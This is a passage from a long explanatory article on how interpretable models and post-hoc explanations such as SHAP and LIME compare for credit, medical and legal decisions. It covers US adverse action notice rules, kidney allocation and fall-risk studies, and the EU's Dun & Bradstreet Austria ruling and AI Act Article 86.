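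Much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods compute different things. LIME estimates slopes, while SHAP divides up the difference between a prediction and the average for a reference group, and two SHAP users may have different reference groups. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share these settings, and advises analysts to check them before drawing conclusions. An applicant who receives a single explanation cannot make that check or know whether another method would have given a different main reason.

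### Different answers from the same method

SHAP can also give different values for the same prediction when it is run again. With d features, an exact calculation needs 2^(d−1) sets of features for each feature, or about 4.2 million for the 23 features in the FICO data. Programs therefore usually use a sample of the sets and a small random sample of the reference population.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, used published research to rate common methods from 1 to 5. For stability, they gave SHAP a 4 and LIME a 1. Experiments with repeated runs suggest that SHAP's rating is too high. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the person fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a different sample of 100 reference people. In one example, a neural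 network refused a loan with high confidence. One run gave the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons, and another gave savings, the checking account and credit history, so the applicant would not know whether to borrow less or save more.

That example, from a set of about 1,000 German loans, is extreme. The leading feature in that dataset kept first place in about 96% of runs. The ranking was much less stable on a set of 45,000 borrowers, where two runs disagreed about the leading feature in 42.9% of comparisons. The contributions changed only slightly between runs. Several features probably had nearly equal contributions, so small errors were enough to reorder them.

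Using the same random sample every time would make the output repeatable but only conceal the uncertainty. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the sample with a compact summary of the population. The runs then agreed with one another, but on the larger dataset 78% to 90% of the explanations had a markedly different top three factors from those calculated with the full training data. They recommend reporting the results of several runs. A lender could then tell an applicant that four factors counted about equally, instead of picking three of them by chance.

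Data preparation can matter as much as the random sample. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped ages into bands without retraining the model. Depending on the setup, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP values while their predicted class stayed the same.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Jacob Selbæk and Hugo Hammer propose a way to test how much of a model each method captures. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. They calculate the explanations on training data, read off the effect of each feature for a new person, add up the effects and compare the total with the model's output.

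Partial dependence and ALE give a curve for each feature. For SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer build one by sorting the training records into about 20 groups by the feature's value and averaging the contributions in each group. They adjust only the overall level of the total, so any accuracy has to come from the explanations.

They applied the test to four kinds of opaque model on 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets, with repeated splits into training and test records. The score is R², which the ICO also suggests for surrogate models. The averages for the real datasets were:

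| Method | Curves added up as they are | Curves rescaled to fit first |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

As a check, the researchers shuffled the values along each curve. The score for partial dependence fell to −0.654, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone, so the test does depend on the information in the curves. LIME gained most from rescaling because its regression shrinks the coefficients, which makes its curves too flat.

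SHAP's lead depends on correlation between features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, no sum of single-feature curves approximates the model better than the sum of its partial dependence curves. In that case, setting everyone's age to 20 gives the same average prediction as looking only at real 20-year-olds, so each curve captures everything that its feature contributes alone. The sum misses only interactions, which are effects that depend on a combination of features and that no sum of single-feature curves can reproduce.

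On the five synthetic datasets with independent features, partial dependence scored higher than SHAP every time, but only by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where features are correlated, SHAP scored higher on 12 out of 13, and its average lead was 0.096. Even at a correlation of 0.85 in the synthetic data, the partial dependence curves reproduced tree ensembles well, with scores around 0.9, but they scored only 0.54 for a neural network. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that the network's outputs were far too high or too low for combinations of features that no real person could have, but they did not test this.

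They also tested the rebuilt predictors on the real outcomes. The SHAP curves produced the AUC of 0.895 mentioned in the first section, just below the additive model's 0.900. Partial dependence reached 0.890, while ALE (0.870) and LIME (0.845) did worse than a plain linear model (0.883). Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat against Rudin's argument, because a developer could keep the opaque model's AUC of 0.917 and lose little of what the additive model would have shown.

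But the same figures also support Rudin. The rebuilt predictors and the additive model both leave out interactions, and interactions probably gave the opaque model its extra 0.017. An applicant refused for a combination such as A and B would receive separate numbers for A and for B, with nothing to show that only the combination counted. The explanations would therefore leave out the part of the model that justified making it opaque. Curves for pairs of features would help, as they did in the pneumonia model, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

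The datasets are also a weak basis for conclusions about people's rights. Three concern patients, and most of the others cover subjects such as wine, concrete, spam and shellfish. None concerns loans, bail or benefits. Selbæk and Hammer left out a German credit dataset because most of its columns have only two values, which makes it useless for comparing curves. They left out another dataset because one very poor partial dependence result dominated the averages.

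### What one explanation rules out

An applicant usually gets one explanation and no access to the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine what she can conclude from it about how the model treats other people. She starts with some background knowledge, such as that the model is a decision tree. Call the set of all models that fit this knowledge F. Her result and her explanation then narrow it down:

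- F_predict contains every model in F that gives her the same output as the real one.
- F_explain contains every model in F_predict that would also give her the same explanation.

The explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample of other people, there is some chance that the models in F_explain allow fewer patterns of predictions for the sample than those in F_predict. An uninformative explanation rules out none of the patterns that were possible before she read it.

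An explanation of the lender's rule about missed payments and addresses can be informative. Suppose the applicant knows that the model is a yes-or-no rule based only on A and B, and knows how common they are. The rule could accept or refuse each of the three other kinds of applicant (A only, B only, neither), so 2³ = 8 rules are consistent with her refusal. Her contributions of 0.64 and 0.24 add up to 0.88, so the average refusal rate is 0.12. People with both features make up 12% of the population, so the rule must accept everyone else, which leaves only one of the eight rules.

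With richer families of models, the explanation may rule out nothing. For example, an applicant may be given a gradient and know only that the model is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere. For any finite sample of other people, and any predictions for them that her own result allows, some differentiable model makes those predictions and still gives her the reported output and gradient. This is possible because no one in the sample is in exactly her position, which leaves a small gap around her. A mathematician can bend the function inside that gap until it has the reported slope at her position, and leave it unchanged outside. Gradients become informative if there is a known limit on how steep the function can be and how quickly its slope can change. Her slope then restricts the outputs in a whole region around her, which may include other people.

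The proof for SHAP uses decision trees of unlimited depth. A person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for records that share at least one exact value with her record. If the features are continuous, such as income measured to any number of decimal places, a random sample of other people will almost certainly share none of her values. A deep enough tree can enclose each of these people in a box so small that it contains no record sharing a value with hers. The tree can then assign any outputs to these boxes without changing her SHAP values, provided that changes elsewhere keep the average the same.

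A decision tree of depth at most K has at most 2^K leaves. A large enough sample uses up all of them, leaving none for adjusting the SHAP values, so the explanation does rule out some possibilities.

Anchors have the same weakness on deep trees unless their precision is exactly 100% or 0%. Counterfactual explanations do too, unless they give the nearest case with a different outcome. Collecting explanations from any finite number of applicants does not help. The problem also applies to additive models if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged. SHAP would give the exact height of the age curve at 45, relative to its average, but reveal nothing about 46, while someone with the readable model could look at the whole curve.

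### Typical models and possible models

These theorems are compatible with the rebuilding test's good results. Selbæk and Hammer measured how well explanations pooled from many people reproduce models that came out of ordinary training. Günther and colleagues prove what one person can rule out with certainty when the model could be any member of a very broad family, including strange models with a separate tiny box around each of thousands of people. Selbæk and Hammer could tell that their own models were mostly better behaved because they ran them on new cases, which an applicant cannot do.

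Certainty is a demanding standard, and people reasonably act on conclusions that are only probable. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could make some models improbable. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for finding bugs or exploring data. Their theorem about SHAP assumes continuous features, but credit and criminal records contain many counts and yes-or-no answers, which are often the same for different people. SHAP may well be informative on such records, but only in a weak sense, since an explanation counts as informative if it rules out even one pattern of predictions.

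The guarantee for trees of limited depth can also be weak for an ensemble. The ensemble for the FICO data has 100 trees, each three questions deep. A single tree equivalent to it could be 300 questions deep, and for trees of that depth the proof guarantees a difference only on samples of about 2^300 people. The theorem works well for a single tree of depth three, which has at most eight endpoints, but the applicant could just read that tree. This fits the conjecture behind the work, that a model allows useful local explanations for everyone only if it is already simple.

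Average results are only limited evidence that an explanation is accurate for a particular person. A score of 0.798 leaves a fifth of the variation in the outputs unexplained, and the errors may be concentrated in one group, as they were with the surrogate for the defendants' risk scores. A provider can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

Günther and colleagues recommend giving people additional information with the explanation, such as how complex or stable the model is. A rebuilding score could serve a similar purpose, especially if an independent auditor calculated it separately for different groups. A rejected applicant could reasonably use the SHAP curves to estimate how the model would treat a slightly different record if the curves reproduced 98% of the variation for applicants like her, but she would know not to rely on them if they reproduced 54%.

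## Loan refusals in the United States and the accuracy lost by transparency

A lender in the United States that refuses someone credit has to tell them why, whatever kind of model it used. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. A 1976 amendment requires them to give specific reasons when they reject an application, close an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit. The letter giving these reasons is called an adverse action notice.

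Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out the detailed requirements. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, summarized them in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The reasons a lender gives for a refusal "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". A lender may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or that her score was too low. It must name the factors it actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal one because it looks odd. The official commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason that a lender must disclose even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

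Congress required lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan so that lenders would have less room to discriminate and applicants could improve their finances or correct a mistake. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can cite "number of satisfactory accounts" without telling her that she has 10 and needed 13.

### Reasons from a points score

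A lender can read these reasons off a points score with very little extra work. The applicant in the first section had 5 points on the five-line FICO score, 3 for her external risk estimate and 2 for having so few satisfactory accounts. Her letter should therefore give those two reasons and leave out the date of her last inquiry, which added no points. Removing either set of points would have put her risk below the lender's 40% cutoff, at 24.4% without the 3 points and 32.0% without the 2.

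The ranking of the reasons still depends on what the applicant's points are compared with. The risk estimate comes first if points are measured from zero. But suppose that approved applicants average 2.1 points for the risk estimate and 0.4 for accounts. She has 0.9 points more than they do for the estimate and 1.6 more for accounts, so the order is reversed. This hardly matters when only two lines counted against her, but on a score with 15 lines and a letter that lists four reasons, the choice of comparison could affect which reasons she sees. Shapley values also depend on a comparison group, but here anyone with the table can redo the sum.

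"External risk estimate" is an accurate but unhelpful reason, because it is itself a score from a credit bureau. A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, partly addresses this by requiring a lender that relies on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The lender must still give its own reasons. The Act's notice requirements also cover employers, landlords and insurers who act on a consumer report, as the CFPB noted in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023).

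### The CFPB on complex algorithms

The 2022 circular was about lenders whose models are too complicated to yield reasons like these. The CFPB wrote that the duty is the same for every credit decision and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. Lenders could not use a complex algorithm that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons.

Under this conditional ban, a lender could keep an opaque model as long as it could get accurate reasons out of it, which depended on post-hoc explanations. The CFPB wrote in an endnote that such methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models."

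The CFPB did not describe a test for whether a lender's stated reasons are accurate. A lender that picks its reasons with Shapley values could change each named factor, one at a time, to a value typical of approved applicants and run the model again. If the predicted risk hardly changes, the reason looks false. This check would catch some false reasons but also reject some valid ones. If a model refuses anyone who has either of two faults, an applicant with both will still be refused after correcting one, even though either fault alone is enough for a refusal. It would also be sensible to run the explanation method twice, given how often repeated SHAP runs named different leading features for the same borrower.

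The CFPB's 2023 circular warned lenders against giving vague reasons by ticking the closest one on Regulation B's sample forms, which list common reasons for refusal. If a model rejects someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably also be too vague, and the letter might have to name the type of shop or the goods. Few lenders would want to send that letter, which gives them some incentive not to use such data.

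An applicant may not understand even a specific reason for a refusal. Rossberg and colleagues tried to address this before training a model. They asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in a dataset, picked the ten features that predicted best, and kept the five of those that people understood most easily. They report that accuracy stayed high. Their data concerned telephone customers and smokers, so lenders would have to repeat the exercise with credit features and their own applicants.

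### Guidance withdrawn, duty still in force

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Acting director Russell Vought explained that the bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on nonbinding documents. He complained that much of the guidance went further than the statutes, but neither of his two examples concerned adverse action notices. He also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

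The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing the circular did not remove it. But the CFPB no longer officially holds that a lender must be able to validate post-hoc reasons. A court could interpret the words "specific" and "accurately describe" to require this, and state attorneys general and other federal regulators can still act. However, a lender with an opaque model faces less risk from the CFPB, which said it would not prioritize enforcement against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance.

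The CFPB has since changed Regulation B as well. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on 29 October 2026. The account comes from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. They object to three changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. The CFPB narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and ended liability for lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification.

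The last change makes opaque models harder to challenge. Under the old rule, people could challenge a model for its effect on a group without knowing how it worked. Now they depend more on showing how the lender treated them, and one applicant's refusal letter rarely reveals a pattern.

Some states are adding their own duties. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks in Colorado will have to disclose that they used AI, show rejected customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes, starting on 1 January 2027. This will help people whose records are wrong. On its own, though, it would leave rejected customers in much the same position as Eric Loomis, who could check his answers but not what COMPAS did with them. The federal notice helps by identifying the few items that mattered.

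### The FICO contest

FICO designed its 2018 contest on the assumption that lenders would want opaque models and need help explaining them. Entrants received the home equity data described in the first section and had to train an opaque model to predict serious arrears, then explain how it worked. A Duke University team that included Rudin found that simple and complex methods were about equally accurate on these data, and it submitted a readable model instead. The entry did not win the main prize, but FICO gave it a separate recognition award.

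The team described the model in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. It sorts the features into ten groups, such as late payments, recent inquiries and use of available credit. Each group has its own small points score, which the logistic formula turns into a subscore between 0 and 1. The model then weights the ten subscores, adds them up and applies the same formula again:

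subscore of group k = σ(aₖ + points for the features in group k)

risk = σ(b + Σ vₖ × subscore of group k)

Here σ is the logistic function, aₖ and b are baselines, and vₖ is the weight of group k. Suppose the late-payment group has a weight of 2, and correcting an applicant's record lowers that subscore from 0.70 to 0.45. The log odds fall by 2 × 0.25 = 0.50, so a 50% risk drops to about 38%. The other nine subscores don't change. For an adverse action notice, the lender can pick the subscores that raised the risk most and name the features responsible for each.

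The Duke team's model had an AUC of 0.806, about the same as that of the hundred-tree ensemble in the first section, so nothing suggests that the team gave up accuracy.

The contest data suit interpretable models unusually well. The credit bureau had already condensed each person's history into 23 meaningful summaries, one of them a complete risk score, so much of the complicated work was done before any contestant chose a method. A lender that gave a model every transaction in a bank account might find a larger difference in accuracy between opaque and interpretable models.

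### Kidneys: rules for most, an opaque model for the rest

A recent medical study found a small but real gap in accuracy between opaque and interpretable models, and identified where it occurs. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recover from deceased donors never reach a patient. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority, and a kidney that many patients decline may deteriorate before anyone accepts it. Coordinators can place a kidney faster by departing from this order, but they then skip patients with higher priority.

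Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system to advise on whether a kidney should stay in the queue or skip it. The system estimates p, the chance that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. The team assigned a loss of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue and a loss of 0.5 to skipping the queue needlessly. The expected loss is then 1 − p for staying in the queue and 0.5p for leaving it. These are equal at p = 2/3, so a kidney should leave the queue if p is lower.

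Two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest, make the estimate. The team calculated a 99% confidence interval for every rule and let a model recommend an action only if the whole interval lay on one side of 2/3. For instance, one branch of the tree had an interval of 0.499 to 0.663, so the tree recommended leaving the queue. Another had an interval of 0.557 to 0.786, so the tree abstained. If both models abstain or they disagree, the system defers the kidney. In practice a person could then decide, but in the study an opaque ensemble of boosted trees (XGBoost) did.

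On 21,574 test kidneys, the combined system was right 80.2% of the time and XGBoost alone was right 81.5% of the time. The difference was very uneven:

| Readable models that recommended an action | Kidneys | Readable rules correct | XGBoost correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and they agreed | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Decision tree only | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Rule set only | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% |
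| Neither, or they disagreed | 1,393 | deferred | 70.4% |

For four fifths of the kidneys, an opaque model was hardly more accurate than the readable ones. The two readable models agreed on about 94% of the best and the worst organs, but much less often on those of middling quality. Roughly three quarters of the extra mistakes came from the 14% of kidneys for which only one readable model made a recommendation. The team could have deferred those to XGBoost too, which would have raised its share of decisions from 6.5% to about 21% and cut the overall accuracy gap from 1.3 percentage points to about 0.3.

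Even the small gap matters to patients. The test data included 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that hospitals had thrown away. The combined system flagged 1,920 of them for faster placement, and XGBoost flagged 2,079, or 159 more. Pollack and colleagues optimistically treat these as organs that patients on the waiting list could have received. The system is only used to decide whether a kidney should leave the queue, and somebody still has to find a patient and a surgeon who will accept it.

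### What reading the rules turned up

The team gave 113 of the readable models' rules to an AI agent based on GPT-6, which compared them with medical research. This would have been much harder with XGBoost. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to a doctor and considering the opposite action for eight.

Six of the eight involved acute kidney injury in the donor. One rule sent kidneys out of the queue if the donor had a good overall quality index, had very high creatinine (a sign of poor kidney function), and had not died from lack of oxygen. Surgeons had often declined such kidneys, but recent studies of transplanted kidneys suggest that an injured kidney can last as long as others if nothing else is wrong with it. The rule, much like the asthma rule for pneumonia, accurately summarised past behaviour that may have been mistaken.

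Some rules look odd even to someone with no medical knowledge. One applies only to kidneys recovered up to 2019, so it can never apply to a newly recovered kidney. Another depends on whether the donor was less than 65 cm tall, presumably to identify babies.

The audit is only a first attempt. The agent chose the papers and wrote the criteria itself, and the studies it relied on covered injured kidneys that surgeons had chosen to transplant, which were probably the better ones. Pollack and colleagues call for a fuller clinical review before anyone acts on the audit.

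A lender could copy the hybrid design, but a rejected applicant is entitled to reasons even if the rules deferred her case. If an opaque model decided the deferred cases, the lender would again have to rely on post-hoc explanations for the least clear cases. It could instead send those cases to a loan officer, who can give reasons, or use the opaque model only to approve people whom the points score would reject. With the second option, each refusal would start from an interpretable score, but an applicant might fairly ask why the opaque model had not approved her.

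### Falls in hospital: a gap against doubtful labels

The gap was wider in a study of falls at three Johns Hopkins hospitals. Nurses there score each patient on 18 yes-or-no items, with points that experts chose. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) kept the form but calculated new points from records. They treated the chance that a patient with score S is at high risk as 1/(1 + e^(−(S − T))), where T is 6 or 13, the two cutoffs that nurses already use. They chose the points that best fitted the records at both cutoffs. No item could have negative points, and within categories such as age, a more serious item could not have fewer points than a milder one.

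The old points had an AUC of 0.86. The new points reached 0.90 and XGBoost reached 0.93. With extra facts from the patient's record, they reached 0.91 and 0.94. So most of the gain over the old points came from fitting the points to data, as with the housing council's printed table, but XGBoost's AUC was still 0.03 higher.

However, the models predicted labels based mainly on the care patients received, not on whether they fell. Only 498 of about 54,000 hospital stays involved a fall, too few for the team's purposes, and precautions had presumably prevented others. The team therefore labelled patients high risk if nurses had consistently used many intensive precautions, such as bed alarms and constant observation, and low risk if nurses had used almost none. The main comparison left out 12,887 stays in between, which makes the task easier for every model.

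XGBoost may simply have been better at predicting what nurses do. Nurses choose precautions partly by looking at the existing score, so the labels depend partly on the form. The results on actual falls are weaker than the AUCs. Of the 108 patients who fell despite a low-risk label, the old points had put 15 in the top category and the best new points put 14 there. Across all 498 stays with a fall, the number in the top category rose from 183 to 249, but the number of stays without a fall in that category also rose, from about 7,100 to 12,900. Precautions may have prevented falls in some of those patients. The study does not report XGBoost's results on actual falls.

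Because the new score is readable, a nurse can see where the labels may have led it astray:

| Item | Old points | New points |
|---|---|---|
| Fell in the six months before admission | 5 | 0 |
| Needs help to move | 2 | 6.5 |
| Altered awareness of surroundings | 1 | 4.0 |
| Sedated procedure in the past 24 hours | 7 | 2.4 |

A previous fall now has a value of zero. That was the lowest value the team allowed, so a negative number might even have fitted the records better. Most nurses would want to know why before they used the form. XGBoost also gave previous falls almost no importance, but someone would have had to run a separate analysis to find that out.

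The team also varied the number of precautions that made a patient high risk. Depending on that number, needing help to move accounted for 11% to 35% of XGBoost's total feature importance, whereas no item's share of the points in the readable score changed by more than 3 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two shares measure different things. It still matters to lenders, because they also have to decide what counts as a bad loan, and the main reason in their refusal letters should not depend heavily on whether they choose 60 or 90 days overdue.

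### Loans that come due later

Researchers usually test a model on cases from the same period as its training data, but lenders use it on people who apply later, when interest rates and unemployment may have changed. Lukas (2026) argues in *Epistemic Compression* that such changes harm complex models more than simple ones, and tests this on loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. Lukas trained the models on 75,088 loans and tested them on 668,651 later ones.

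A neural network designed for tables started with the highest AUC, 0.720, but lost 0.039 on the later loans. Boosted trees lost 0.020, and a logistic regression with eight expert-picked features gained 0.020. If the models started close together, as the two opaque ones did, differences of this size could erase or reverse an opaque model's lead.

Lukas ranks models by how little they change, but a stable model can still perform worse. On records of 68,546 stays in intensive care, a neural network's AUC for predicting death fell from 0.954 to 0.760, while a logistic regression's rose from 0.733 to 0.739. The network still ended 0.021 ahead. Part of its decline may have come from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training cases, rather than from a change in medicine.

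Lukas also compared published results from 15 fields. Simple models did better in eight of the ten fields where conditions change over time. This is weak evidence, because Lukas chose the fields and scored them. In one of the two exceptions, a complex model was better at predicting which psychiatric patients would return to hospital. A later analysis found that it had learned from administrative details such as medication times, which followed the nurses' shift changes, so it would have lost its advantage as soon as the hospital changed its rota.

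### A thousand decisions in every 100,000

If an opaque model is one percentage point more accurate, choosing a readable one means 1,000 more wrong decisions for every 100,000 applicants. Some are refusals of people who would have repaid, and others are loans to people who default, which cost the lender money and can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal would have. The 1,000 is a net figure. For example, the models might disagree on 5,000 applicants, with the opaque model right in 3,000 cases and the readable one right in 2,000.

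If a researcher tests on only a fifth of the FICO data, a one-point difference may be due to chance, as it could be with the rule lists for defendants. The kidney test set was ten times as large, so its 1.3-point gap is unlikely to be.

Suppose the one-point loss in accuracy is real, and the lender refuses 40,000 of the 100,000 applicants. If 5% of those refusals are due to mistakes in people's records, 2,000 people are wrongly refused. To make up for the lost accuracy, readable reasons would have to help 1,000 more of them, or half, get the decision reversed than post-hoc reasons would. Many people never reply to a refusal. If only 2% of refusals are due to mistakes, there are 800 to correct, and even correcting all of them through individual appeals would not make up for the lost accuracy.

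Faults in the model itself affect many more people at once. In the kidney study, the audit recommended further review of rules that had decided 2,710 cases, or about 12,600 per 100,000. If doctors found and corrected errors in a tenth of those decisions, that would roughly cancel the 1,300 or so extra errors per 100,000 that came from using readable rules. A review of XGBoost might have found some of the same faults, but the reviewers would have had no list of rules to check.

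The two numbers also measure error differently. The 1,300 errors are disagreements with surgeons' past decisions, while the audit checks whether those decisions were right. If surgeons were wrong to turn down injured kidneys, some of XGBoost's extra accuracy came from copying their mistake more closely.

Loan data have the advantage of recording whether borrowers repaid, rather than what a loan officer thought of them. But a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Accuracy measured on past loans is therefore good evidence of how a model performs on borrowers like those the lender approved, but much weaker evidence of how it performs on the people it refuses.

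## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: explaining a credit score to the person refused

American lenders must give their reasons without being asked, but in the European Union someone who fails an automated credit check usually has to ask for an explanation. The leading case on what explanation she can expect began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit ratings, had found her not creditworthy, and CK wanted to know how the company had reached that result.

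The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people find out what data a company holds about them. If the company also makes automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), recounts how hard CK found it to use this right. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to give her this information, but the company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her. So far it had given her a score and mentioned that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court held that this was not enough.

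CK had won, but she received nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the company had already done its duty. She challenged the city in the Vienna Administrative Court, where the judges saw clear signs that the company's information was false. That information showed CK had very good credit, but the real assessment had rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. Factors, values and intervals sound like a points table, so the score may have been opaque only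 because the company kept it secret, as seems to be the case with COMPAS.

### What the company must explain

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much explanation the GDPR requires. On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce a specific result, such as a credit profile. It derived this from the purpose of the right. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions, give their own view and have a human step in, and they cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for a decision.

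The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The person must be able to tell which of her data the company used, however complicated the calculation is. The expert's formula would therefore not have been enough by itself. A five-line points score with the applicant's own figures filled in probably would be, because it is not a complex formula.

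The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler option, a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Such a statement would not explain how the model works internally.

Some national courts had required less disclosure. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), an Amsterdam appeals court required only the overall weights a system used across all cases, and Austria's federal administrative court took a similar view. CK could learn from such weights that address counts for, say, a fifth of the score, but not whether her address had counted against her.

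The judgment is weaker on how people can verify an explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation is true. The CJEU replied that she can check her own data under a different part of Article 15, and that the company must explain why its "equal weighting" result differed from the real one. It did not give her a general way to test an explanation. CK knew something was wrong only because the company had described her as a good risk after the operator refused her. If the false explanation had ended in a bad score, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

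### Trade secrets

If a company believes that a full explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because authorities must weigh the interests case by case and a country cannot fix the result in advance.

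This goes further than the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS, where the justices upheld a sentence without learning how the score worked. But the applicant may still see only part of what the judge sees, and a judge may need an expert to make sense of the rest, as the Vienna court did. Getting an explanation also takes persistence. CK's dispute was over a contract that would have cost her €120 a year, and more than five years passed between her first court victory and the CJEU's judgment.

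### When a score counts as the decision

The phone company, not Dun & Bradstreet, refused CK. This matters because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A credit bureau could say that it only supplies a score, and its client could say that it doesn't know how the score was calculated, leaving the applicant with nobody to ask for an explanation.

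The CJEU put CK's case on hold until it had dealt with this problem in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, which it decided on 7 December 2023. As Górski explains, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bureau's client "draws strongly" on it when entering, carrying out or ending a contract. The bureau, as the party that knows how the score works, therefore has to explain it.

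A bank may still dispute whether the test is met by saying that the score was one factor among many, as Houston's school district said about its teacher ratings. An applicant who disagrees needs evidence of how the bank treats other people with similar scores, and she is unlikely to have any.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

A newer right makes that argument unnecessary for loans. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 has applied since 20 November 2026, through the national laws that implement it. Article 18(8) lets a consumer ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing of her data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the result. The assessment only has to "involve" automated processing, so a lender cannot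 avoid the duty by having an employee approve each refusal.

The directive also requires lenders to assess people using only relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The directive would probably not have helped CK, though, because an ordinary monthly phone plan is payment for a service and not a loan.

Górski finds the required content "anything but clear". A lender could take "logic" to mean a bare notice that it used AI, a list of the input data, or a full set of formulas. The wording is close to the GDPR's, so courts will probably interpret it in line with CK's case.

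### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for hiring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

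Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so it could help a benefit claimant whose case an official decided using a risk score. But it applies only where no other Union law grants the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring.

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act, partly because the technical standards were late. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not change Article 86. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main duties on Annex III systems, are delayed to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its own starting date did not change.

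Article 86 may still be of little use before December 2027, because Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, has been postponed. A company could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet, so nobody can rely on Article 86. A claimant could answer that Annex III already lists the system, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. Both readings are plausible, and only a court can decide between them.

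Older systems are a bigger problem. Under a revised transitional rule, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private employer that installs a screening tool in 2027 and never redesigns it might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

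### No duty to choose a readable model

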